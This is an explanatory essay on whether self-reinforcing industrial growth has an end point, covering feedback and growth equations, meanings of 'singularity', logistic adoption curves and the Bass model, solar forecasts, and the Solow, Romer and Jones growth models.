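# Self-reinforcing industrial growth and its limits: does an open-ended technological process have an end point?

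## Feedback, equilibrium and what it means for growth to have a limit

Self-reinforcing industrial growth is growth in which part of what industry makes adds to its capacity to make more. Factories produce machines, some of which equip other factories, and the techniques engineers learn help them find others. Economists, physicists, systems modellers and philosophers disagree about whether this process levels off, settles into a constant rate, leads to a decisive event, or has no end point.

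Machine tools are the clearest case, and their feedback loop yields better machines as well as more of them. A machine tool is a powered machine, such as a lathe or a planer, that cuts metal to an accurate shape. Before about 1800, mechanics shaped machine parts largely by hand. Marx argued in *Capital Volume One* that this held back the whole of industry, because the work was close to an art and the number of people who could do it rose only gradually. In his account, the slide rest removed this limit. He credited the English engineer Henry Maudslay with this device, a carriage that holds the cutting tool and guides it in place of the worker's hand. Industry could then "construct machines by machines". The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *Maudslay Production Lathe, circa 1800* puts the accuracy of one surviving lathe at several thousandths of an inch. According to the entry, this accuracy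 let Maudslay's firm make tools and engines to an unprecedented standard and opened the way to still higher precision.

The feedback loop in industrial growth runs through the whole economy, not just machine tools. In *The Tin Woodman and Mother Machines*, Fagan recalls an operator telling him that "You can make a Bridgeport on a Bridgeport" (a Bridgeport is a milling machine), but immediately cautions against taking this literally. A milling machine does not smelt its own iron or generate its own power. Anything the loop needs but cannot multiply may slow it down.

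In *Structural Analysis of Real Capital Formation*, the economist Adolph Lowe (1955) separated equipment that makes equipment from equipment that makes consumer goods. Halevi (2016) explains that Lowe saw machine tools as the branch that can reproduce itself and also supply all the others. But a lathe can't make parts for looms and parts for other lathes at the same time. Suppose a country's machine tools, if used only to make more machine tools, could build new ones equal to 20% of the stock each year, while 5% of the stock wears out. The stock would then grow by 15% a year. If the tools spend half their time making looms and ovens instead, they build only 10%, and the stock grows by 5%.

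"End" and "limit" have several meanings when we ask whether a loop like this has an end point, and of what sort. People often answer that nothing grows for ever, or that technology always finds a way round, without distinguishing these meanings.

### Feedback and equilibrium

Feedback occurs when the output of a process returns to it as an input. Positive feedback increases the process's further growth, while negative feedback counteracts change and returns the system toward a set state.

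The governor that James Watt adapted for his steam engine in 1788 works by negative feedback. The engine turns a spindle from which two heavy balls hang. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and pull on levers that partly close the steam valve. The engine then slows, the balls drop, and the valve opens again. Physicist James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) defines a governor as the part of a machine that keeps its velocity nearly uniform. Watt's governor can't keep the velocity exactly uniform because the balls move only after the velocity has changed.

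A microphone near its own loudspeaker is the standard example of positive feedback. The speaker's sound enters the microphone, comes out louder, and enters again. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the volume climbs in steps. With the microphone 30 metres from the speaker, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to travel between them.

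Sound feedback builds to a howl when each pass around the loop returns more sound than went in. If each pass returns half, a sound of strength 1 adds 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and the total approaches 2. So positive feedback does not by itself produce runaway growth, and even the howl stops getting louder when the amplifier reaches full output.

An equilibrium is a state that a system has no internal tendency to leave. It is stable if small disturbances die away, as they do in an engine with a good governor, and unstable if they grow. For example, silence is an unstable equilibrium in a room where a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the amplifier is turned up, because a cough can grow into a howl.

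### Four growth equations

Let x be the quantity that grows (the number of machine tools, total output, the stock of useful techniques) and let dx/dt be its rate of increase at a given moment.

The simplest assumption is that additions are proportional to the stock, x, so that twice as many machine tools build twice as many new ones. Then dx/dt = kx, and growth is exponential. With k at 0.05, or 5% a year, x doubles about every 14 years.

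Logistic growth adds a limit, K, to exponential growth: dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K). While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As x approaches K, the bracket shrinks toward zero and growth dies out. Expanding the right-hand side gives kx − kx²/K, a positive-feedback term minus a negative-feedback term that is negligible at first. The equation has an unstable equilibrium at zero, since a single machine tool is enough to start growth, and a stable equilibrium at the ceiling, K.

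In hyperbolic growth, dx/dt = kx^r with r above 1, doubling x more than doubles the rate at which it grows. This could happen if a larger stock of techniques made each engineer better at finding new ones. With r = 2, k = 0.05 per year and a starting value of 1, the first doubling takes 10 years, the second 5 and the third two and a half. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 20 years, and x goes to infinity at year 20, which mathematicians call a singularity.

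A narrower class of equations produces growth faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic. One example is dx/dt = x ln x, where ln is the natural logarithm. Ord suggests it might arise if x is a number of researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, because colleagues' results help a little. These two effects multiply to give double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For growth to start at x = 1 with a rate of 5%, the equation becomes dx/dt = 0.05x(1 + ln x).

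The table compares the four paths. Each starts at 1 and at first grows by 5% a year, compounded continuously, except the logistic, which grows slightly more slowly.

| Year | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola, r = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 19 | 2.58 | 2.59 | 4.88 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.71 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
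| 50 | 12.0 | 12.2 | about 72,000 | – |
| 100 | 129 | 148 | about 10^64 | – |
| 200 | 957 | about 22,000 | above 10^9,500 | – |

For the first 19 years, the logistic and the exponential differ by less than 0.2 per cent. No economic statistic is that accurate, so an observer in year 19 could not tell from the record whether a ceiling existed, let alone how high it was. By year 100 the gap is obvious. The logistic has its largest annual increase around year 138, when it passes 500, half its ceiling, and by year 200 it has almost stopped growing.

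Hyperbolic growth is hard to recognise early for a similar reason, at least when r is only slightly above 1. With r = 1.1 the path still has a singularity, but not until year 200. In year 19 it has reached 2.71, compared with 2.59 for the exponential. A small error in measuring r therefore shifts the estimated date of the singularity by generations.

The double exponential grows absurdly fast and yet is finite on every date. Its doublings take about 10.5 years, then 6.9, then 5.1, and they go on shortening roughly as the fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 do, a series whose sum has no bound. Ord states the general test: add up the time that each small gain in x requires, all the way to infinity, and the model has a singularity only if the total is finite. He draws an awkward consequence from it. The test concerns the whole range of x, so without a strong assumption about the form of the equation, no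 finite stretch of data can confirm or exclude a singularity. (These equations also treat feedback as instantaneous, and a singularity is harder to get once each round takes time.)

### Five things that an end can be

A ceiling is a level that a quantity can approach or reach but cannot pass. Logistic growth has a ceiling even though positive feedback drives it, so a self-reinforcing loop is not evidence that growth has no ceiling. A ceiling also does not guarantee that growth will level off smoothly, because growth can overshoot a sustainable level and then fall.

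Some growth models reach infinity at a finite date, which hardly anyone takes literally. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "singularity", including progress that becomes infinite in finite time, and remarks that few people, if any, find that one plausible. Ord is likewise unsure that anyone in the field expects it. Those who use such models expect them to fit for a while and then fail, because something too small to include in the equation becomes dominant before the date. That could be a ceiling, in which case the true path looks hyperbolic for a while and then flattens. The date is still informative, because the present pattern must break by roughly then.

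A steady state is a condition in which something no longer changes, but writers disagree about what that something is. Some mean that the levels of output and population are constant, while growth economists usually mean that growth rates are. Lowe called a constant rate of change "dynamic equilibrium", as opposed to the stationary kind. If an economy with 100 lathes and 300 tonnes of steel has 105 lathes and 315 tonnes a year later, it has grown, but it still has three tonnes of steel per lathe. This is balanced growth, an equilibrium with no upper limit on size. It can also arise without anyone aiming for it. Sandberg describes a model by the economist Wassily Leontief in which each industry needs fixed amounts of the others' products. If the industries reinvest everything, the system tends toward fixed proportions and one common exponential growth rate.

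In balanced growth, only the proportions and the growth rate stay constant, while the quantities themselves can grow without limit. The philosopher Nick Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, writes that all equilibrium models work by correcting drift, like a thermostat or a governor that holds an engine at one speed. That is a fair description of models in which the quantities stay constant.

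A culminating event ends a process by putting another in its place. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known example in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it would be the last invention people need ever make. Machines would then replace human invention as the driver of technical progress, which would speed up. A culminating event does not require acceleration, however. Sandberg sketches a case in which human ability stays constant while machine ability rises at a steady rate until it overtakes human ability, and the world is different afterwards.

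The last sense is a prediction horizon, a date beyond which forecasting fails. It is associated mainly with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence, said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030, and called the event "a point where our models must be discarded". Part of his evidence was that his fellow science-fiction writers, whose work is to extrapolate, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and even stories about interplanetary empires now seemed to lie beyond it. In his slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) wrote that "singularity", a word borrowed from mathematics, need not mean that anything becomes infinite, and that what lies beyond it is "intrinsically less knowable" than what came before.

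Vinge's event is thus both a culminating event and a prediction horizon, which may be why people so often confuse the two. They differ because a horizon limits what forecasters know, and growth beyond it may continue or stop. One contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a set of replies collected by the economist Robin Hanson, observed that whoever passed beyond the horizon would still have to obey the laws of physics and could not fly faster than light. In that case, growth would have a limit beyond the horizon. Vinge also described a future without his event, in which nobody manages to automate the design of ever more complex hardware and its performance levels off. He thought people would probably remember it as a golden age, and that it would also be "an end of progress".

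### Six views of where the process leads

All the main positions allow for machines helping to make machines. They differ on how strong and quick this feedback is, whether anything in it stays scarce, and where the physical limits lie.

- Growth curves level off as adoption curves do: technologies and economies follow logistic paths, and the acceleration of recent centuries is the lower half of an S.
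- Diminishing returns lead to a steady state: each further machine per worker adds less than the one before, so accumulation alone cannot keep output per worker rising.
- A finite planet must end material growth, because its stocks of materials and its capacity to absorb waste are bounded, and the end comes either by design or through overshoot and decline.
- Industrial capitalism escapes every equilibrium: for Land, commerce and industry excite each other in a runaway circuit that has no goal outside itself and "grows in order to grow".
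- Growth accelerates toward a date: the growth rate has itself risen with population and knowledge over the long run, and extrapolating that rise leads to a finite time by which the present regime must give way.
- Self-reproducing industry grows fast until it meets a distant ceiling: once machines can do all the work of making machines, output doubles quickly, and it goes on doubling until energy, matter or space runs short at a level far above today's.

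## The view that growth curves level off as adoption curves do

New products and techniques tend to spread along a logistic curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as fewer people are left to adopt them. Some forecasters regard this pattern as a natural law and expect it to hold for technology as a whole, so that growth will slow down much as it sped up.

### The evidence from adoption

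The best-known case is the spread of hybrid corn on American farms. Breeders produce hybrid corn by crossing inbred lines, and by most estimates it yielded 15 to 20 per cent more than older varieties. Iowa's farmers planted it on 6 per cent of their corn acreage in 1935 and on 90 per cent in 1940. In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the records of 31 states and 132 smaller districts, and showed that three numbers were enough to describe each curve: its starting date, speed and ceiling. Louisiana started about nine years after Iowa, moved less than half as fast, and had a ceiling of 53 per cent of its corn acreage, compared with 100 per cent in Iowa.

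Griliches attributed the different ceilings to profitability. The new seed was profitable for every farmer in good corn country, so they all switched, but some farmers in poor corn country would have lost money on it and kept the old seed. He also found that short-run changes in prices and incomes hardly affected the curves. Even for tractors, a large investment, only the worst years of the Depression had a visible effect. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), he showed the same S-shape for combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters.

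Results in industry were similar. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways, most of which required heavy new equipment. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, reports that it took 7.8 years on average for half the firms in his samples to adopt an innovation, with a range from 0.9 to 15 years. Every firm in each sample eventually adopted the innovation.

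Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, turned the pattern into a forecasting tool. Let f be the new technology's share of a market. It gains share in proportion to the share it already has and to the share the old technology still holds:

df/dt = bf(1 − f)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 1. It implies that ln(f/(1 − f)) rises by b every year, so its graph against time is a straight line. Once the new technology has a few per cent of the market, a forecaster can in principle draw a line through the first points and extend it to predict later shares. If b is 1, the share goes from 12 to 88 per cent in four years, and if b is 0.5 it takes eight. Fisher and Pry found that the model fitted a wide variety of substitutions remarkably well.

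The physicist Cesare Marchetti extended this to the world's energy supply, treating wood, coal, oil, gas and nuclear power as technologies competing for one market. The forecasts have been less accurate there. His curves showed coal nearly disappearing by the early twenty-first century, but it still supplies about a quarter of the world's energy.

Theodore Modis, a forecaster who estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves, gives the most careful general argument. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) expects logistic growth only where a "species" can multiply and its members compete for a niche of finite size. Products and techniques can both be species in this sense. He argues that, under natural circumstances, a species multiplies until it fills its niche. Since a logistic curve looks exponential at first, the absence of a visible slowdown is not evidence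 against his argument.

When Modis suggested to Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic curve, Marchetti agreed and added that so will "anything that begins and ends an existence". Modis took this as a provocation. If a logistic curve fits everything, a good fit does little to explain why growth stops.

Griliches's 1957 article on hybrid corn gave no theoretical reason for using a logistic curve, according to David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*. Mansfield later supplied one, borrowed from the study of epidemics, in which people who have adopted an innovation meet people who haven't and tell them about it. But other mechanisms can produce much the same curve. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, argues that hybrids had no clear economic advantage in 1936. In his account, the first farmers switched because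 of a publicity campaign by the Department of Agriculture, whose head had founded the largest seed company. Later farmers switched because a hybrid survived the droughts of 1934 and 1936. For tractors, Stokey describes a model by Manuelli and Seshadri in which rising farm wages speed up adoption.

In his introduction to *R&D and Productivity*, Griliches (1998) recalled that he was "not entirely happy" with a curve driven by time alone. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model driven by improving seed and falling prices. The choice of model affects forecasts of where growth levels off. If the curve comes from news spreading through a fixed population, the ceiling is the size of that population, but if it comes from quality and price, the ceiling changes with them.

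### The Bass model

Marketing researchers mostly use a version that separates people who act on their own from people who imitate. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on past sales of eleven products, where it predicted the size and date of the sales peak well.

Suppose that M people will eventually buy a dishwasher and that N of them have bought one so far. Bass assumed that someone who has not yet bought one does so in the coming year with a probability of roughly p + qN/M. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers influences that do not depend on earlier buyers, such as advertising. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures the influence of earlier buyers, which grows with their share of the market, N/M. The number of people left to persuade is M − N. Multiplying the probability by this number gives the rate of sales:

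dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

As N rises, the first bracket rises, which is the positive feedback, and the second falls, which is the negative feedback. If p is zero, the equation becomes the plain logistic with growth rate q and ceiling M. Somebody must then buy the first dishwasher for a reason outside the model, because there are no earlier buyers to imitate.

To find the peak, write F for N/M, the share of eventual buyers who have bought. Then dF/dt = p + (q − p)F − qF². This is a parabola in F, and its top is at F = (q − p)/2q. Solving the equation for time, starting from no buyers, gives

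F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

and the peak comes ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch.

*Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of notes on marketing research, gives average values for developed countries of 0.001 for p and 0.51 for q. With a million eventual buyers, sales start at 1,000 a year. By the time 100,000 people have bought, each remaining person's yearly probability of buying has risen from 0.1 to 5.2 per cent, and sales run at 46,800 a year, of which imitation accounts for 45,900. Sales peak at about 128,000 a year after 12.2 years, when just under half the buyers have bought. By year 20, about 98 per cent have bought.

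The date of the peak depends heavily on p. The notes report average values from 0.0007 to 0.03 for p, and from 0.38 to 0.53 for q. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, sales start at 30,000 a year and peak after 6.2 years. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that products with a long gap between development and launch tend to have a lower p and a later peak. (The notes also put the average time to peak sales in developed countries at 16 years, later than the 12.2 calculated here. The two need not agree, because the average of many products' peaks is not the peak of a product with average coefficients.)

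### What sets the ceiling

In the Bass model, feedback affects how fast the market fills but not M, the eventual number of buyers, which the modeller chooses in advance or estimates from data. Doubling q, the imitation coefficient, from 0.51 to 1.02 moves the sales peak from year 12.2 to year 6.8, but the number of buyers at the end is still a million. The Fisher–Pry model has a stricter limit, because it tracks a technology's share of a market, which cannot exceed 100 per cent.

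Griliches noted that seed companies could increase the supply of hybrid seed exponentially, but that the amount of corn farmers planted limited the market. Hybrid seed did not lead farmers to plant more corn, or at least his model did not account for it.

Machine tools are different. A new lathe may go to a factory that makes more factory equipment, and that factory then wants lathes of its own. Part of the market for lathes is thus a product of the lathes. Suppose the ceiling K in the logistic equation is always some multiple of present output, K = cx, with c above 1. Then

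dx/dt = kx(1 − x/K) = kx(1 − x/cx) = k(1 − 1/c)x

The x inside the bracket cancels out, leaving exponential growth at the rate k(1 − 1/c), which never levels off. If k is 5% a year and the ceiling is always twice present output, output grows 2.5% a year and doubles about every 28 years. If the ceiling is always only 10% above output, growth slows to about 0.45% a year but still doesn't end. Throughout, the ceiling holds growth back, and output remains a fixed fraction of it.

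A rising ceiling doesn't always keep growth from stopping, however. Suppose the ceiling K rises only with the square root of output x, as K = 10√x. As output grows twenty-five-fold, from 1 to 25, the ceiling rises only fivefold, from 10 to 50. The two meet at 100, and growth stops there. For growth to continue indefinitely, the ceiling has to keep rising at least in proportion to output.

The ceiling may also rise for reasons that have nothing to do with x, such as population growth. If the ceiling rises by 2% a year and k is 5%, output settles at 60% of the ceiling and then grows by 2% a year. The outside cause then sets the long-run growth rate, and stronger feedback only brings output closer to the ceiling.

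Both sides can therefore accept the logistic equation and the hybrid corn data. They disagree about whether growth uses up a fixed supply or also produces more of what it uses. Adoption studies can't resolve this disagreement because they measure shares of a population or market, which can't exceed 100 percent.

American corn yields kept rising after the adoption of hybrid corn levelled off. By 1960, farmers were planting hybrids on 96.3 per cent of their corn acreage, so a forecast of agricultural progress based on the adoption curve would have wrongly predicted a halt around then. Sutch gives the average yield as 25 bushels an acre before 1936 and 135 in 2000–2002. He also reports a trial in which a seed company grew 41 of its popular hybrids, released between 1934 and 1989, in adjacent fields. Newer hybrids tended to yield more, with an average gain of 1.16 bushels an acre for each year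 of release. Fertiliser and machinery also contributed to the overall rise, and Sutch thinks it is impossible to separate their effects from those of the hybrids.

Griliches called hybrid corn "an invention of a method of inventing", since breeders had to develop new strains for each region and could go on improving them. He also raised his estimates of the ceilings at which adoption would level off. In his thesis he put them at 60 per cent in Mississippi and South Carolina. Three years later he expected the South to settle at 70 to 80 per cent, and wrote that a ceiling changes with better hybrids and better markets for corn. The economist Metcalfe draws the same lesson from Mansfield's work, distinguishing the logistic law, which describes how rival innovations displace one another, from the logistic curve, which is only one of the paths the law can produce.

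### New curves on top of old ones

People who doubt that growth will level off usually grant that each technology has a ceiling. Vacuum tubes reached theirs, and engineers turned to transistors. If every new technology starts its S-curve from a higher base, the envelope (the line along the top of all the curves) can keep rising even though each curve flattens. For example, if a new technology arrives every 14 years and has twice the ceiling of the one before, the envelope rises by about 5% a year.

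Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another. He even gives a rule for a smooth succession: the new process should be about 3 per cent complete when the old one is about 90 per cent complete. His answer to the argument from the envelope is that S-curves also nest, so that a large one can break down into a cascade of smaller ones. The envelope itself would then be an S-curve with its own ceiling. Modis does draw one S-curve on a very long timescale, for classical music, which on his account began its development in the fifteenth century and reached a ceiling in the twentieth. (He admits that he drew this one from qualitative arguments alone.)

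His second answer is for people who object that a powerful new product will upset the forecast. He asks how often that happened during the years the data cover. If it happened many times, the trend already includes the effect of new products, and the forecaster should not add it again. Only something without precedent in the data, such as a nuclear war, is a good reason to discard the curve.

The second answer is a good reply to someone who adds a hoped-for breakthrough to a trend that past breakthroughs produced. But we cannot use it to predict where the trend leads, because we would expect a past full of new technologies both on the lower half of a large S-curve and on an endless exponential.

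A cascade of small, nested S-curves can add up to a large S-curve, or just as well to an exponential, as in the example of the doubling ceilings. Modis therefore needs a reason to think that the large curve has a finite niche, and his own conditions make one hard to find. He says that the species has to be well defined and should not change much as it grows. He thinks an S-curve describes the Soviet Union better than the United States, because people of different cultures kept arriving in the United States and changing it. Industrial technology meets these conditions very poorly, since steam engines multiply in one century and computer chips in another.

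Modis allows one other justification. A forecaster may infer logistic growth from the fit alone if the data already fit a large section of an S-curve. For technology as a whole, that would require data from well past the point where growth starts to slow.

### Estimating the ceiling early

Early in an S-curve, a small error in the measured growth rate can greatly change the estimated ceiling. On a logistic path, the growth rate falls below its initial value in proportion to the ratio of output to its ceiling, so this decline is the only sign of the ceiling in the data. Suppose growth started at 5% a year and is now measured at 4.5%, which implies that output is at a tenth of its ceiling. If the true present rate is 4.75%, output is at only a twentieth of its ceiling, and the error of a quarter of a percentage point has halved the estimated ceiling.

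Alain Debecker and Modis measured the problem in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They generated artificial data from logistic curves, added random errors and fitted about 35,000 curves to the results. As a rule of thumb, if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10 per cent, the estimated ceiling will be within 20 per cent of the true one, with 90 per cent confidence. (Modis later gave the confidence as 95 per cent.)

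That is respectable accuracy, but somebody who does not know the ceiling also does not know whether the data have reached the halfway point. The artificial data also followed a logistic curve, so the 20 per cent figure does not account for the risk that a real process has some other shape or that its ceiling moves.

Modis adds that fitting programs are biased toward low ceilings, and that noise in the data makes this worse. To compensate, he makes several fits with different weights and keeps the one with the highest reasonable ceiling. His forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18 per cent too low ten years later. As he points out, this was within the expected error, but it was in the direction of the bias he had warned about.

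Solar power is a harder test of this view. At the end of 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity. That year the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030. The world passed that figure in 2016, and in 2025 China alone added about 315 gigawatts.

The agency did not fit a logistic curve, and its scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies. Its failure is therefore evidence against expert judgement about when growth would slow, and only indirectly against Modis.

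A logistic curve would have done badly too. World capacity was roughly 300 gigawatts at the end of 2016 and 2,200 at the end of 2024. The logistic curve through these two figures and the one for 2009 has a ceiling of about 3,200 gigawatts and a midpoint around the end of 2022. It implies that the world would add about 250 gigawatts in 2025, which is less than China alone added. Three points make a crude fit, and Modis would give more weight to the latest years, which would raise the ceiling. But the data appear to cover more than half of the curve, so by the rule of thumb the error should be below 20 per cent, and the true ceiling under about 3,900 gigawatts. If the world adds 500 gigawatts a year, it will pass that level in 2028.

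Solar growth has slowed in percentage terms, as the S-curve view predicts. Capacity doubled about every 1.9 years between 2009 and 2016, and about every 2.8 years between 2016 and 2024. Yearly additions may now be falling too in China, the largest market. Early in 2026, the country's photovoltaic industry association forecast additions of 180 to 240 gigawatts for the year, well below the 2025 figure. Yearly additions on a logistic curve peak at the midpoint, so China may be about halfway to its ceiling. But the drop could also be a temporary effect of policy, because the government ended guaranteed prices for new solar projects in mid-2025 and developers rushed to finish theirs before the deadline. The installation figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

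## The view that diminishing returns bring the economy to a steady state

According to the S-curve view, the market limits growth because it fills up once everyone who wants a product has it. Most growth economists place the limit in production instead. A workshop that gives each worker a first lathe will make far more, but a fifth lathe per worker adds almost nothing because nobody is free to run it. Economists call this diminishing returns, and it happens when one input increases while the others stay the same. On this view, only new ideas can keep raising incomes forever, but economists disagree about whether ideas have diminishing returns too.

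### Mill's stationary state

The classical economists of the early nineteenth century expected capital accumulation to end by itself because land was scarce. As population grew, farmers would have to work poorer soil, food would become more expensive, and profits would fall until nobody had much reason to invest. John Stuart Mill, in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), called the end of this process the stationary state, in which capital and population no longer increase. He thought the richest countries were always close to it but had not reached it because "the goal itself flies before us". They would reach it very soon if they stopped improving their techniques and stopped sending capital abroad.

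Mill's predecessors dreaded a stationary economy. Adam Smith assumed that most people would be poor in one, and J. R. McCulloch measured prosperity by high profits, which growth gradually reduces. Mill replied that wages depend on how many workers share the available capital. He argued that growth would not prevent poverty unless people limited the size of their families, and that if they did, they could live comfortably without it. He thought the most advanced countries needed better distribution more than higher output. He also disliked the "trampling, crushing, elbowing" of a society in which everyone struggles to get ahead, and he wanted some land to stay wild.

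In Mill's stationary state, inventors could go on improving machines, and the improvements would shorten the working day instead of increasing output. Mill doubted that any machine so far had lightened anyone's daily work. But the shorter day depends on people choosing leisure. By Mill's own account, improvements keep the economy from reaching the stationary state, so if people used them to produce more, accumulation would start again.

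### Solow's steady state

In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), Robert Solow left land out of his model. He assumed that doubling both machines and workers doubles output, so returns diminish only when machines per worker rise.

Let k be capital per worker, and let each worker produce k^α, with α between 0 and 1. People save a share s of output and invest it, which adds s·k^α per worker each year. Wear and tear removes a share δ of the capital. The workforce grows at a rate n, and equipping the newcomers as well as everyone else takes another nk. So

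dk/dt = s·k^α − (n + δ)k

and capital per worker settles where s·k^α = (n + δ)k. (Solow counted output after replacing worn-out machines, so δ does not appear in his own version.)

In an economy with α = 1/3, a saving rate of 24%, annual depreciation of 5% and annual workforce growth of 1%, a worker with capital k = 1 produces 1 and saves 0.24. Upkeep (replacing machines and equipping new workers) takes only 0.06, so capital per worker grows by 18% a year. At k = 4, output per worker is 1.59 and saving is 0.38, but upkeep takes 0.24, so growth in k falls to 3.5%. At k = 8, output is 2 and saving and upkeep are both 0.48, so k stops growing. Because k grows when it is below 8 and shrinks when it is above 8, the equilibrium is stable.

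The whole economy still grows by 1% a year, along with its workforce. This is balanced growth, but nobody gets any richer.

Saving more raises output per worker to a higher level but doesn't keep it growing. In *Economic Growth and Capital Accumulation* (1956), Trevor Swan, who reached the same result independently, imagined a thrift campaign that suddenly doubles the saving share. In the example above, going from 24% to 48% raises output per worker from 2 to 2.83, where it levels off again. Consumption per worker ends up slightly lower than before, at 1.47 instead of 1.52. Even if people saved everything, output per worker would level off at 4.08.

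This contradicts the arithmetic of Lowe's machine tools, where using more of the tools to make tools permanently raised the growth rate. The results differ because each of Lowe's tools builds the same number of new tools however many there are, which amounts to α = 1. With α = 1 in Solow's equation, the first year's 18% growth would continue forever.

Diminishing returns alone don't guarantee a steady state, however, as Solow pointed out. Suppose each worker produces k^(1/3) + 0.3k. Returns still diminish, but an extra unit of capital always adds at least 0.3 to output, of which people reinvest 0.072. Upkeep takes only 0.06, so capital per worker never stops growing, and its growth rate approaches 1.2% a year. For growth to stop, the contribution of an extra unit must eventually fall below (n + δ)/s, which is 0.25 here, as each worker has more machines to run.

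Incomes in rich countries have kept rising for two centuries. Solow's model can account for this only through technical progress, which it takes as given. If output per worker is A·k^α and A, the level of technology, rises by 1% a year, then income per worker eventually grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast, or 1.5% a year in the example, because some of the extra output is reinvested in machines.

### Ideas that build on ideas

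Paul Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, brought technical progress inside the model. He started from the premise that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person can use an idea without leaving less of it for others. He gave the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours designing a hard disk drive and then builds a factory with 100 workers. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. If it also doubles the design work and gets a better drive, its storage output triples. Ideas and physical inputs together therefore have increasing returns.

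Romer assumed that new designs come from skilled people in research, H, working with all the designs that already exist, A:

dA/dt = δHA

An engineer today gets more done than one a century ago because she can use everything engineers have learned since. A research staff of size H adds to the stock of knowledge, A, at a rate of δHA, where δ is the productivity of research (not depreciation, here and in the rest of this section). Dividing by A gives a growth rate of δH, so a research staff of fixed size produces growth at a constant rate forever, and doubling the staff doubles the growth rate.

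Romer acknowledged that, because he had made new ideas exactly proportional to old ones, unbounded growth was "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He chose that proportionality partly because it was convenient and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that opportunities for research were diminishing.

Charles Jones objected in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995) that industrial countries had not grown faster as their research efforts expanded. His *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002) reports that American income per person grew by 1.75% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95% a year from 1950 to 1994. The growth rate was close to constant, although the number of researchers had multiplied.

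Jones proposed a more general equation:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers. If λ is below 1, doubling L less than doubles the flow of ideas, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. Ord calls β the "fishing-out effect". When β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as people use up the easier ones.

Romer's equation is the case in which λ = 1 and β = 0. With a constant research staff, growth is steady only if β is exactly zero. If β is slightly lower, growth accelerates to a singularity, and if it is slightly higher, growth slows down. Exact proportionality is a reasonable expectation in production, because duplicating a factory and its workforce should double output, but nobody has a comparable argument for new ideas.

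To find the long-run growth rate in Jones's model, divide the equation by A. The growth rate of A is then δ·L^λ/A^β. It can stay constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same pace. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, this means that λn equals β times the growth rate of A, so A grows at

λn/β

If A grows faster than this for a while, A^β rises faster than L^λ and growth slows, so the path is stable. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth because research within the model produces the growth, but population growth, which the model takes as given, determines its rate.

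Jones's model also depends on an exact proportionality, since the population growth rate n is constant only if a population twice as large adds twice as many people each year. This is easier to justify than Romer's assumption, because people have children at much the same rate whether there are a million or a billion of them. But n could still fall to zero or below.

### How quickly research productivity falls

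*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures how fast the difficulty increases by calculating research productivity, the percentage growth produced per researcher. This is the growth rate of some result, such as chip density, crop yields or the productivity of the whole economy, divided by the effective number of researchers. The paper estimates that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

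The density of transistors on chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Under Romer's equation, the increase in research effort should have made growth 23 times as fast.

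When λ is 1, β is the percentage by which research productivity falls each time A rises by 1%. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, estimates from these studies that β is about 3, so after A has doubled, the economy needs eight times as many researchers to keep growing at the same rate. Chips are a much more favourable case than the 18-fold figure suggests. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over some twenty doublings of density, so each doubling raised the number needed by only about 16%, and β is about 0.2.

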